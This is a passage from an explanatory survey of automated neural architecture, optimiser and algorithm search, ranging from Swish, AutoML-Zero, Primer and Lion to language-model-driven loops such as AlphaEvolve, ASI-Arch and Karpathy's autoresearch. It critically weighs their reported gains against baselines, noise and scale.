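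More recent changes to the Transformer have a similar record. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them in models with 1.2 billion weights. (The paper counts 20 because it includes the unmodified model.) They trained the unmodified model three times to measure random variation between runs, and averaged accuracy over 12 language tests. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference.

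With 19 comparisons, however, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%, if the comparisons are independent. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after a strict correction for this. One of these, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts on models with 3 billion weights.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained seven other promising variants at the larger size. All seven still beat the unmodified model, but their order changed. Softpick fell from first among them at 1.2 billion weights to sixth, and a combination that had been within the noise at the smaller size came first. The researchers trained each larger model only once, so the exact order means little. The results suggest that tests on small models can help screen out bad changes but are a poor way to pick the best of several good ones.

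Validation loss can also mislead a search. One variant, sigmoid attention, had a loss only 2.4% worse than the unmodified model's, but its accuracy on the language tests was 16 percentage points lower.

### Faster optimisers, retested

Similar problems affect claims about optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Most language models use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, but many papers claim that a newer optimiser trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning all of them with equal care.

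For each optimiser, the group changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the validation loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data. To measure an optimiser's speedup over AdamW, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss and divided that by the number the optimiser had used.

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier claims of larger speedups had relied on a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because Lion, an optimiser discovered by a program, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

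The advantage also shrank as models grew. Muon and Soap, two of the best alternatives, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with around 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon no longer scored higher than AdamW on language tests, averaging 67.0% compared with AdamW's 67.2%.

Fully tuning every optimiser at 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much computation, so Wen's group predicted the settings with formulas fitted to the smaller models. They checked the AdamW formula with one complete search at the larger size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. This supports using fitted formulas for tuning, at least over a modest increase in size.

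Comparisons partway through training were unreliable because the optimisers' ranking often changed as the learning rate fell. The ranking may also depend on batch size. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below Mars, another alternative, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the other study used much smaller batches.

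Wen's group predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion weights trained on a standard amount of data. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 1.2 billion weights. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger language model, however, chose a version of Muon.

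## Can search discover new algorithms instead of choosing among known parts?

Lion, one of the optimisers Wen's group compared with AdamW, came from a search over short computer programs. The searches behind NASNet and DARTS could only rearrange existing operations, such as convolutions and pooling. A search that builds its candidates from addition, multiplication and square roots could in principle find a new operation or training rule.

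Good candidates become rare in wide search spaces. Almost any random architecture in the DARTS search space works well, while most random programs do nothing useful. If one candidate in 20 is good, random search needs about 60 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. If one in ten million is good, it needs about 30 million. Searches in wide spaces therefore usually start from a design that already works, or use trials so small that a computer can run thousands per second.

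### Swish

A neural network applies an activation function separately to each number that passes between its layers. The usual choice in 2017 was ReLU, max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a better one.

Each candidate activation function was built from one or more small units. A unit takes two numbers, applies a function such as squaring or sine to each, and combines the results, for example by multiplying them. With 25 functions of one number and 10 ways of combining two, a single unit allows at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 candidates, few enough for a program to test them all. Chaining several units gives about 10¹² candidates. For these larger spaces, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose which candidates to test, as in the NASNet search. Each candidate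 replaced ReLU in a small image network, which then trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

Simple functions did better than complicated ones. The group tried eight of the best in three larger networks, and only two matched or beat ReLU in all three. One was max(x, σ(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The other was Swish, which the designers of MobileNetV3 later simplified to h-swish:

Swish(x) = x · σ(βx),

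where β is either fixed or learned during training. At β = 0, Swish is just x/2, and for very large β it is almost the same as ReLU. With β = 1, it turns 2 into 1.76, −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. Ramachandran's group chose Swish because it had generalised better in early experiments, although max(x, σ(x)) was slightly more accurate in two of the three networks on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, Swish raised the median accuracy of the phone-sized NASNet-A from 73.6% to 74.9%. It raised MobileNet's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.2%, but so did PReLU, an older human design. On Inception-v4, a larger network, Swish raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, and two older functions did better.

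*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes Swish as the first activation function to come from an automated search. It credits the β = 1 version to Elfwing and colleagues, who had already proposed it for reinforcement learning.

Many language models now use Swish inside a gated layer. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced such layers in 2016. A gated layer computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them through σ and multiplies the two. Noam Shazeer tried other functions in place of σ in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). With Swish, the feed-forward part of a Transformer becomes

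(Swish₁(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂,

where W, V and W₂ are weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This design, SwiGLU, is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which adds that the reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

The subscript in Swish₁ means β = 1, so these models use the function Elfwing's group had designed by hand, in a layer people also designed. The search probably helped by showing that the function worked well across many image networks, but it did not produce SwiGLU.

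### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. They argued that narrow search spaces favour human designs, and that building such spaces takes up the time AutoML is supposed to save.

A candidate is a program with three functions, all initially empty. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn receives the correct answer and changes the memory. Each line applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices. These are operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, but they exclude derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

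The search used regularized evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet. A mutation inserted or deleted a line, changed one of a line's inputs, or replaced a whole function with random lines. The main task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, each compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. Each processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, partly because the search skipped programs whose predictions matched an earlier program's.

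To measure how rare good programs are, Real's group generated random programs for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program at the right length. Even so, only about one random program in ten million did as well as a hand-written one. Evolution succeeded five times as often, and its lead grew on harder tasks, where good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹².

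The group then generated data with small neural networks. Random search found no solution, but evolution did. When the data came from one network, the winning program contained that network's weights as constants. Fixed constants no longer worked when the data came from many networks with different weights, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. This result is less surprising because the researchers had again fixed the program's length and allowed only operations that such a network needs.

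The next experiment removed these hints and used the photographs. The best program makes two noisy copies of the input x, a = x + u and b = x − u, where u is random, and computes its prediction from aᵀWb, where W is a matrix of weights. It scales each gradient to length one before updating W, and makes its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques, but nobody had put them into the search space.

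After tuning, this program reached 84.06% accuracy on pairs of full-size CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network and 77.65% for logistic regression. Each baseline was tuned with as much computation as the evolved program's search and tuning combined. Both baselines are weak by modern standards because neither uses convolutions.

Evolution also adapted an existing algorithm to its task. When the search started from a working neural network and had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added random noise inside the network, which helps prevent memorisation. With 800 examples, none of 30 runs did. When training was short, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that fell during training, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times as long.

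People still set important limits on the search. The programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out methods that compare examples within a batch. They had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues also spent a lot of time making the evolved programs usable. For example, a program might use the squared length of a vector as its learning rate because the value happened to suit the search tasks. A person had to find that line and replace it with a constant before tuning the learning rate for a new task.

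### Primer

A search that starts from a working design can cover a wide space with realistic trials. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used this approach to look for a Transformer that would predict text better after a fixed amount of computation. The candidates were programs made of basic operations, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them.

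In this space, 78% of random programs the same length as a Transformer failed within five minutes of training. The researchers therefore filled the initial population with copies of the Transformer. The evolutionary search tested about 25,000 candidates, which took an average of 1.1 hours each on a TPU chip. They then retrained the best 100 and kept the winner, Primer.

Because Primer differed from the Transformer in many ways, So's group tested the changes separately in two codebases. They recommend only two as a simple upgrade. The first squares the output of ReLU, giving max(x, 0)². The second modifies attention, which compares a query vector for each token with key vectors for other tokens and then mixes their value vectors. It adds a small convolution that combines each entry of these vectors with the same entry for the two preceding tokens. Of the other changes, some helped only in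 certain settings, one usually made the model worse, and a few, such as multiplying a signal by −1.12, had no meaningful effect.

So and colleagues report that Primer matched T5, a Google language model from 2019, with 4.2 times less computation. They also compared it with a stronger baseline, a Transformer with several later human improvements, including SwiGLU. All three models had about 537 million weights:

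| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Improved Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 TPU-hours | 4,600 TPU-hours | 3,800 TPU-hours |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 TPU-hours | 8,300 TPU-hours |

At the first target, human improvements to the Transformer had already achieved most of the saving, and Primer needed only 17% less computation than the improved Transformer. At the harder target, it needed half as much. These ratios depend on how long the baseline trains, because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as training continues. Researchers could therefore exaggerate a saving by training the baseline longer than necessary, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

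The advantage held in a larger test with 1.9 billion weights, where Primer matched an ordinary Transformer while using a third as much computation. In models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, Primer's changes did no better than the improvements designed by people.

### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to optimisers. Each candidate was a program that took the weights, their gradients, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returned a change to the weights. The search could use 45 mathematical functions.

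Chen's group first tried two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. They then ran an evolutionary search starting from copies of AdamW. It clearly beat both random search and a search that only adjusted AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much computation. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

Each trial took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could require over 10,000 times as much computation. Many programs improved on the small trials while getting worse on larger ones, and this began early in half of 50 searches. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on tasks 10 times as large, and those that beat the baseline moved on to tasks 100 times as large.

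The program the researchers chose still needed editing. By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's lines had no effect, and software could remove these automatically. The remaining lines included an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that clipped large gradients. The researchers deleted the hyperbolic cosine because the program never used its result, and the other two because quality didn't drop without them. They also noticed that three lines that together divided m by √(m²) just computed the sign of m.

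The result was Lion. For a weight w with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, it performs three steps:

1. c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)
3. m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and the standard values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. Suppose m = 0.02 and g = −0.1. Then c = 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, which is positive, so the weight falls by η, apart from weight decay. It would fall by the same amount if c were 8. Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which also stores a running average of squared gradients.

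Even the constants are partly a human choice. In the evolved program, two lines update the average using the constants 0.899 and 1.109, which together give β₂ ≈ 0.997. Chen and colleagues round them to 0.9 and 1.1, which lowers β₂ to 0.99 and shortens the average's memory from about 330 steps to about 100.

Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. The gain was only 0.65 points when the training photographs were distorted more strongly, and 0.1 points on ResNet-50. Lion was also tested on language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, trained on a very large dataset. It gave the same perplexity as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, but slightly better average scores on language tasks. The later retest by Wen's group found only modest speedups over AdamW for any of the alternatives.

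Google has used Lion to train a model for its search advertising. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, notes that a short, readable rule like Lion is easier to analyse than a large learned optimiser. But it also notes that any optimiser discovered on small tasks needs careful testing at full scale.

### Rules stored in a neural network

A learned optimiser is a neural network that receives gradients and returns changes to the weights of the model being trained. Its update rule is encoded in its own weights, so nobody can simplify it by deleting lines of code the way Chen's group simplified Lion.

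Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO, an optimiser made of neural networks, on a much larger scale than earlier optimisers of this kind. A tiny network with four units per hidden layer computes the change to each weight of the model being trained. A larger recurrent network sets the tiny network's weights, using information such as the training loss and the share of training completed. To improve VeLO, the researchers made small random changes to its weights, used each version to train models to completion, and shifted VeLO towards the versions that gave a lower final loss.

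Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly 120,000 TPU-days. That is about 40 times as many as the search for Lion took, although the chips may have differed. The idea was to train VeLO once and then use it on many tasks without tuning. On a set of 83 small tasks, VeLO always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it was more than four times as fast. On over 85% of the tasks, it also beat a version of AdamW tuned by trying 1,000 configurations.

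VeLO did worse on tasks unlike those it was trained on. It fell behind tuned optimisers in models with more than about 500 million weights and in runs longer than about 200,000 steps. When training a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than untuned Adafactor. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a re-examination of VeLO, notes that users must also specify the number of training steps in advance. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO struggles to continue a run beyond that number.

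Researchers at DeepMind have applied a similar approach to reinforcement learning. A game-playing agent normally learns from its rewards by standard rules, which often use a value function to predict future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) called it an open question whether an automated method could find alternatives to such basic concepts.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much stronger rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions that have no fixed meaning at first. A second network, the meta-network, starts with random weights and defines the loss that trains both the choices and the predictions. Many agents learn with it, each in its own environment, and the program calculates how to change the meta-network so that they perform better. After this process, the meta-network can train new agents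 in other environments.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more unseen environments, the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. New agents still had to learn each game, but they did so using the rule already discovered. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and improved when they trained it on more varied environments. Some of its predictions indicated when large rewards were coming, or how random the agent's future choices would be.

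### How new were the results?

Swish was the least novel of these results. The search space already included σ(x₁) · x₂ as one of its ten ways of combining two numbers, so the search only had to substitute βx for x₁ and x for x₂. Other researchers had also already published the β = 1 version. AutoML-Zero found known techniques too, but it built them from much simpler parts.

Primer's changes used known parts in new places. Researchers had already studied squared ReLU, and they had used similar convolutions in Transformers. But So and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had shown squared ReLU to be useful in a Transformer or had put the convolutions at that point in attention.

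Lion has a better claim to novelty. People had already designed optimisers that use only the sign of an averaged gradient, but Lion also uses two different averaging rates. When Chen's group used a single rate, the accuracy of an image Transformer fell from 80.8% to at most 79.9%, below AdamW's 80.1%. Lion's advantage in that test therefore depended on the second rate, the unfamiliar part of the rule.

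DiscoRL may be at least as novel, but its novelty is harder to judge because researchers have to infer its rule from a network's behaviour.

People intervened most after the search with Primer and Lion. They recommended two of Primer's changes and left out most of the rest, and they rewrote Lion's program. With Swish, they mainly chose between two finalists. With VeLO and DiscoRL, the trained network was the published method, so people made most of their choices before training, when they picked the network's inputs, structure and training tasks. Metz's group still had to add weight decay to VeLO by hand before it could reliably train a language model with 100 million weights.

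## What changes when a language model proposes the experiments?

The searches behind Primer and Lion changed their programs at random, and most random changes to a working program break it or do nothing. A language model has learned from research papers and a great deal of training code, so it can propose changes for a reason. Since 2025, several groups have used one in a loop like this:

1. A script gives the language model the current training code, the results of earlier trials and a goal, such as a lower validation loss.
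2. The model writes a new version of the code, usually with a short explanation of the change.
3. The script runs the new code for a fixed time and measures the result.
4. If the score has improved, the new code replaces the old. Otherwise the script discards it, but the result stays in the record that the model reads next time.

Apart from the second step, this is ordinary evolutionary search with a population of one. The second step greatly enlarges the search space because the model can add a new type of layer, rewrite the optimiser or delete code, whereas a hyperparameter optimiser can only choose values from ranges people have listed. People still choose the file the model may edit, the measure of success and the length of a trial.

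The model also uses knowledge that a statistical optimiser lacks. Ferreira and colleagues describe a search in which CMA-ES proposed settings and a language model could overrule them. In one trial, the model changed the batch size from 61 to 64, a power of two, which suits graphics processors. It also switched every layer from long-range to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The trial gave the best score up to that point in the search. CMA-ES uses only settings and scores, so it could have learned the benefits of these changes only by trial and error.

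TPE can propose a configuration in seconds on an ordinary computer, while a language model needs a graphics processor or a paid service. Weak models also write code that doesn't run. When Ferreira's group used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, to edit training code, 87% to 94% of its trials failed.

### AlphaEvolve

Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It keeps a population of programs, as regularized evolution does, but Gemini models write the changes. *ArchAgent* (2026) shows how people set up such a search. The researchers connected AlphaEvolve to a processor simulator and asked it for better ways to decide what to remove from a full memory cache. AlphaEvolve wrote each rule in C++, the simulator measured how many instructions the processor completed per cycle, and the scores guided the next generation. AlphaEvolve could have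 rewritten any part of the simulator, but the researchers restricted it to the cache rules.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. Training splits large matrix multiplications into blocks that fit a chip's memory, and the best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices. Novikov's group reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing them, which made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini models therefore helped speed up the training of later Gemini models slightly, by improving a choice that engineers already knew they had to make.

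Block sizes are also unusually easy to test, because the answer must stay the same and the running time is quick to measure. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASI-Evolve* that AlphaEvolve's trials are small and usually change a single function or a short piece of code. A new network architecture takes much longer to judge because the network has to be trained first.

### ASI-Arch

Much the same team had already tried this harder task with a system called ASI-Arch, which they used to look for better forms of linear attention (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*). Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so the work only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention designed by humans.

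For each new candidate, ASI-Arch picks one of the ten best architectures so far as the parent and four from the next 40 as further examples. It adds relevant notes from a library of about 150 entries, which the researchers drew from roughly 100 papers. A language model then writes an explanation and the code together. Other language model calls check that the idea is new and the code is sound, and repair the code if training crashes.

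The program ranks trained candidates by

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + J],

where the first two terms measure the improvement over DeltaNet in training loss and test scores, and σ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. J is a mark between 0 and 1 that a language model awards for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. A third of the score is therefore a language model's opinion. Its influence grew during the search, because σ flattens out as the measured improvements get larger. Xu and Liu's group wanted this effect, to encourage varied designs, but it makes a rising fitness score weaker evidence of better networks.

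To guard against false successes, the program discarded any candidate whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, since a network that can see the next token before predicting it will have a very low loss. At the second stage, it also changed later tokens in a text and checked that the network's processing of earlier ones stayed the same.

| Stage | Weights | Training tokens | Architectures tested | Outcome |
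|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the checks |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 set new records among linear-attention designs |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | best gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet |

The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days. That is less than half the figure for the NASNet search, on much faster chips.

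The final test compared the five architectures with three human designs on 14 sets of questions:

| Architecture | Average accuracy | Training speed, tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 5,063 | 11.4 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 4,959 | 11.5 GB |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 4,476 | 11.3 GB |
| ASI-Arch, five designs | 51.11% to 52.01% | 3,426 to 4,168 | 16.3 to 22.8 GB |

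Xu and colleagues emphasise the best of their five designs, which gained nearly three times as much over DeltaNet as Mamba2 did. But the five gained 0.56 points on average, with 0.77 on the eight tests that had guided the search and only 0.29 on the six new ones.

Differences of this size can also come mostly from one test. Gated DeltaNet, a later human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than the original, and about four fifths of that gap came from a single test of yes-or-no questions.

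The new designs are also slower to train. DeltaNet could process 21% to 48% more text in the time one of them takes, and every architecture in the comparison trained on the same amount of text. Xu and Liu's group consider the speeds close enough for practical purposes, but these results don't show whether the new designs would win with equal computing time.

The number of successful architectures grew almost in proportion to the number of trials, which the group take as a sign that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But the count would grow this way if a constant share of candidates beat a fixed baseline, even if later successes were no better than earlier ones. The steady improvement in the loss and test scores of the best 50 candidates is better evidence of progress.

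The group also used a language model to classify the source of each design idea. Among the 105 successful architectures, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to the library of human papers, 44.8% to the results of earlier trials and 6.6% to original thinking. For the other architectures, the original share was higher, at 10.4%. Most of the successful architectures combined familiar parts, such as convolutions and gates that control how much of a signal passes through. The researchers think relying on proven ideas is sensible in such a specialised field.

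Some of the lessons carried over to other designs. ASI-Arch turned its findings into general rules and used them to modify three other 340-million-weight networks that use linear attention or related methods. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, the network most similar to DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

In another test, ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code, each made 120 attempts with the same language model. ASI-Arch produced a valid, trained architecture in 37.4% of them and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-Arch's checks and repairs evidently helped, though the test doesn't show how either system compares with random changes to DeltaNet.

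### ASI-Evolve and the AIRA systems

ASI-Evolve extends the loop from architectures to training data and learning algorithms. Its architecture results match ASI-Arch's in number of trials (1,773), successes (105) and gain (0.97 points), so they are probably not an independent success.

The other two results are new. ASI-Evolve wrote rules for cleaning text before training, which raised the average test score by 3.96 points and the MMLU score by more than 18. It also changed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for improving a language model's reasoning. Models trained with the new versions scored up to 11.67 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and up to 5.04 points higher on OlympiadBench. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain is about three and a half more correct answers. For both tests, Xu and colleagues quote the best result among several algorithms.

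In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Meta used one system, AIRA-Compose, to arrange known building blocks and another, AIRA-Design, to write new ones. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to test networks with millions of weights, and the system then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some based on the Transformer and some combining it with Mamba, a state-space design.

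At a billion weights, the new architectures consistently beat Llama 3.2, a human design from Meta. The best Transformer variant improved accuracy by 2.4% and the best hybrid by 3.8%. They also beat the designs from Composer, an earlier automated search, and that comparison is a better test of what the agents added. Testing at a billion weights removes some of the doubt about whether advantages found in small models last as models grow, but the Evolved Transformer also looked good in small models and fell behind at larger sizes.

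AIRA-Design had more mixed results. Its 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for tasks with very long inputs. The best mechanisms came within 2.3% of the leading human design at matching documents and within 2.6% at classifying text, but didn't beat it on either task. The agents did better at improving a training script from autoresearch, a project that had made this kind of search famous two months earlier.

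### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, had a coding agent run experiments on nanochat, his small open-source language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The system, which Karpathy called autoresearch, needs one file that the agent can edit, one measure of success and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

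Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes cut the time a 24-layer model took to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Testing on a larger model is an important check because an agent that tries 700 changes and keeps those that lower the loss will keep some that helped only by chance, and those wouldn't speed up a different model. But the 11% is measured against Karpathy's own settings, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary optimiser would have done as well.

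Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML with autoresearch. He replied that older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from past experiments and use the internet. He expects all the leading AI companies to adopt the method, though Kahn notes that their training code is far longer than autoresearch's 630 lines.

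Many useful changes to a training script are new values for existing settings, which a hyperparameter optimiser can find once somebody has listed the settings. In a Hacker News exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026), achierius asked for examples of changes the agent had made that an automatic tuner would have missed. Karpathy described a second round, which cut the training time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The agent mostly tuned settings, but it also wrote new architecture code, including an extra skip connection, and some of this helped. A tuner could have tried this code only if somebody had written it first, although Karpathy had also helped the agent by telling it where to look.

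### A controlled test of the dispute

Ferreira and colleagues used the autoresearch script to compare nine search methods: four classical, four based on language models, and one hybrid. They ran three 24-hour searches with each method, using five-minute trials. Eight methods tuned the same 14 hyperparameters. The ninth was a code-editing agent which, like Karpathy's, could change anything in the training file.

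The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each method's three best scores.

| Method | Can change | Mean best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
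| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | all training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | all training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Settings-only agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

TPE, a method from 2011, tied with an agent that used one of the strongest language models of early 2026. The gap of 0.0002 between them is well within the uncertainty, which is about ten times as large with three searches each. Both were clearly better than random search.

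The agent that used a language model to choose values for the 14 settings did worse than random search. It made very small changes and stayed close to its starting point. Two versions of LLAMBO, another method based on a language model, explored widely but ran out of memory in about half or more of their trials. They kept failing this way even though they had the full list of earlier failures. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 ran out of memory in only 5% of its trials.

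The hybrid, Centaur, had the best average. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but in 30% of trials a language model is given the proposal, along with the mean, step size and covariance matrix behind it, and can choose a different configuration, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whether or not the language model changed the configuration.

Centaur's lead over TPE is a little more than twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few searches. How much the language model contributed is also uncertain. In the one search that Ferreira's group examined in detail, the model made 32% of the choices but only 25% of the improvements. A model with 0.8 billion weights scored 0.9744 when it made 10% of the choices, almost as good as Opus 4.6 making 30%. When a 27-billion-weight model made 80% of the choices, the score worsened to 0.9902, worse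 than random search.

These results support Karpathy's critics on ordinary tuning. If the useful changes are to learning rates, batch sizes and model dimensions, an old optimiser finds them at least as well as a language model does, even though the comparison leaves out the time language models spend writing their proposals. But somebody first had to give the optimiser sensible ranges for all 14 settings, while the code-editing agent needed only the script and a page of instructions. The agent's main advantage may be that it saves this work.

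The test is less useful for judging Karpathy's remark about architecture search, because it included no NAS method. The agents also had no access to the internet or to research papers, and Karpathy considered that access an important part of his system. The study covers one task, and language models have improved since. Pepe and colleagues report a score of 0.968 on the same benchmark from an agent using Claude Opus 4.5, which would beat every average in the table. But scores are comparable only between runs on the same hardware, because a faster chip processes more text in five minutes.

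### Do agents use the larger search space?

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than adjust numerical settings. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, used Li's own software, Orze, to run 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in the results and hyperparameters 6%.

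This figure comes from an analysis of variance, which groups the trials by architecture and calculates

η² = (variation between the group averages) / (total variation).

Suppose two trials with one architecture score 0.90 and 0.92, and two with another score 0.55 and 0.57. The group averages differ by 0.35 and the scores within each group by only 0.02, so architecture accounts for 99.7% of the variance in scores (η²). This figure would be the same whether an agent or a person chose the four trials or they were picked at random.

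In Li's second dataset, for example, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 trials, all with randomly drawn configurations. The 94% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from 838 trials spread very unevenly over 12 architectures and falls to 50% when every group has ten trials.

The agents mostly chose from a fixed set of options. There were six pretrained networks for extracting features from the video, five ways of combining the features over time and four ways of summarising the result, for a total of 120 architectures. With the listed loss functions and training settings, there were 108,000 combinations. All of the top 100 trials, including the best, used V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video. This was a good choice, but a random search over the same options would use V-JEPA 2 in about one in six trials.

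The agents went beyond the listed options once, when they proposed joining the features from three of the networks. They tried more than 50 versions, and the best ranked tenth overall.

Li's comparisons with other search methods don't settle how much the agents contributed. Random search and TPE both beat the agents over the first 50 trials, but they drew from the 3,003 configurations the agents had already chosen. Li therefore trained 172 new random configurations. After 50 trials their best score was 0.965, against 0.985 for the agents. But the agents had a long head start, because their trials were counted only from the last software repair, after they had worked for weeks and settled on V-JEPA 2.

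Another weakness is that the agents kept proposing values for settings that bugs had disabled, until people found the errors. Before they were repaired, bugs silently changed about 8,975 experiments. For a long time, for example, the code ignored the agents' choice of loss function and always used the same method of summarising features.

Other records suggest that agents usually stay close to familiar designs. *1GC-7RC* (2026) describes 245 runs in which seven agents each attempted seven small machine-learning tasks five times. Six of the agents kept to one family of architectures per task. When the task was to train a small text model, three agents used newer components such as SwiGLU, while four kept an older standard design and tuned it more carefully. The three with the newer design had the lowest overall scores in the benchmark. Knowing the latest architecture was therefore not enough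 to score well, but the newer components may not have caused the low scores, because the agents ran on different language models and the scores cover all seven tasks.

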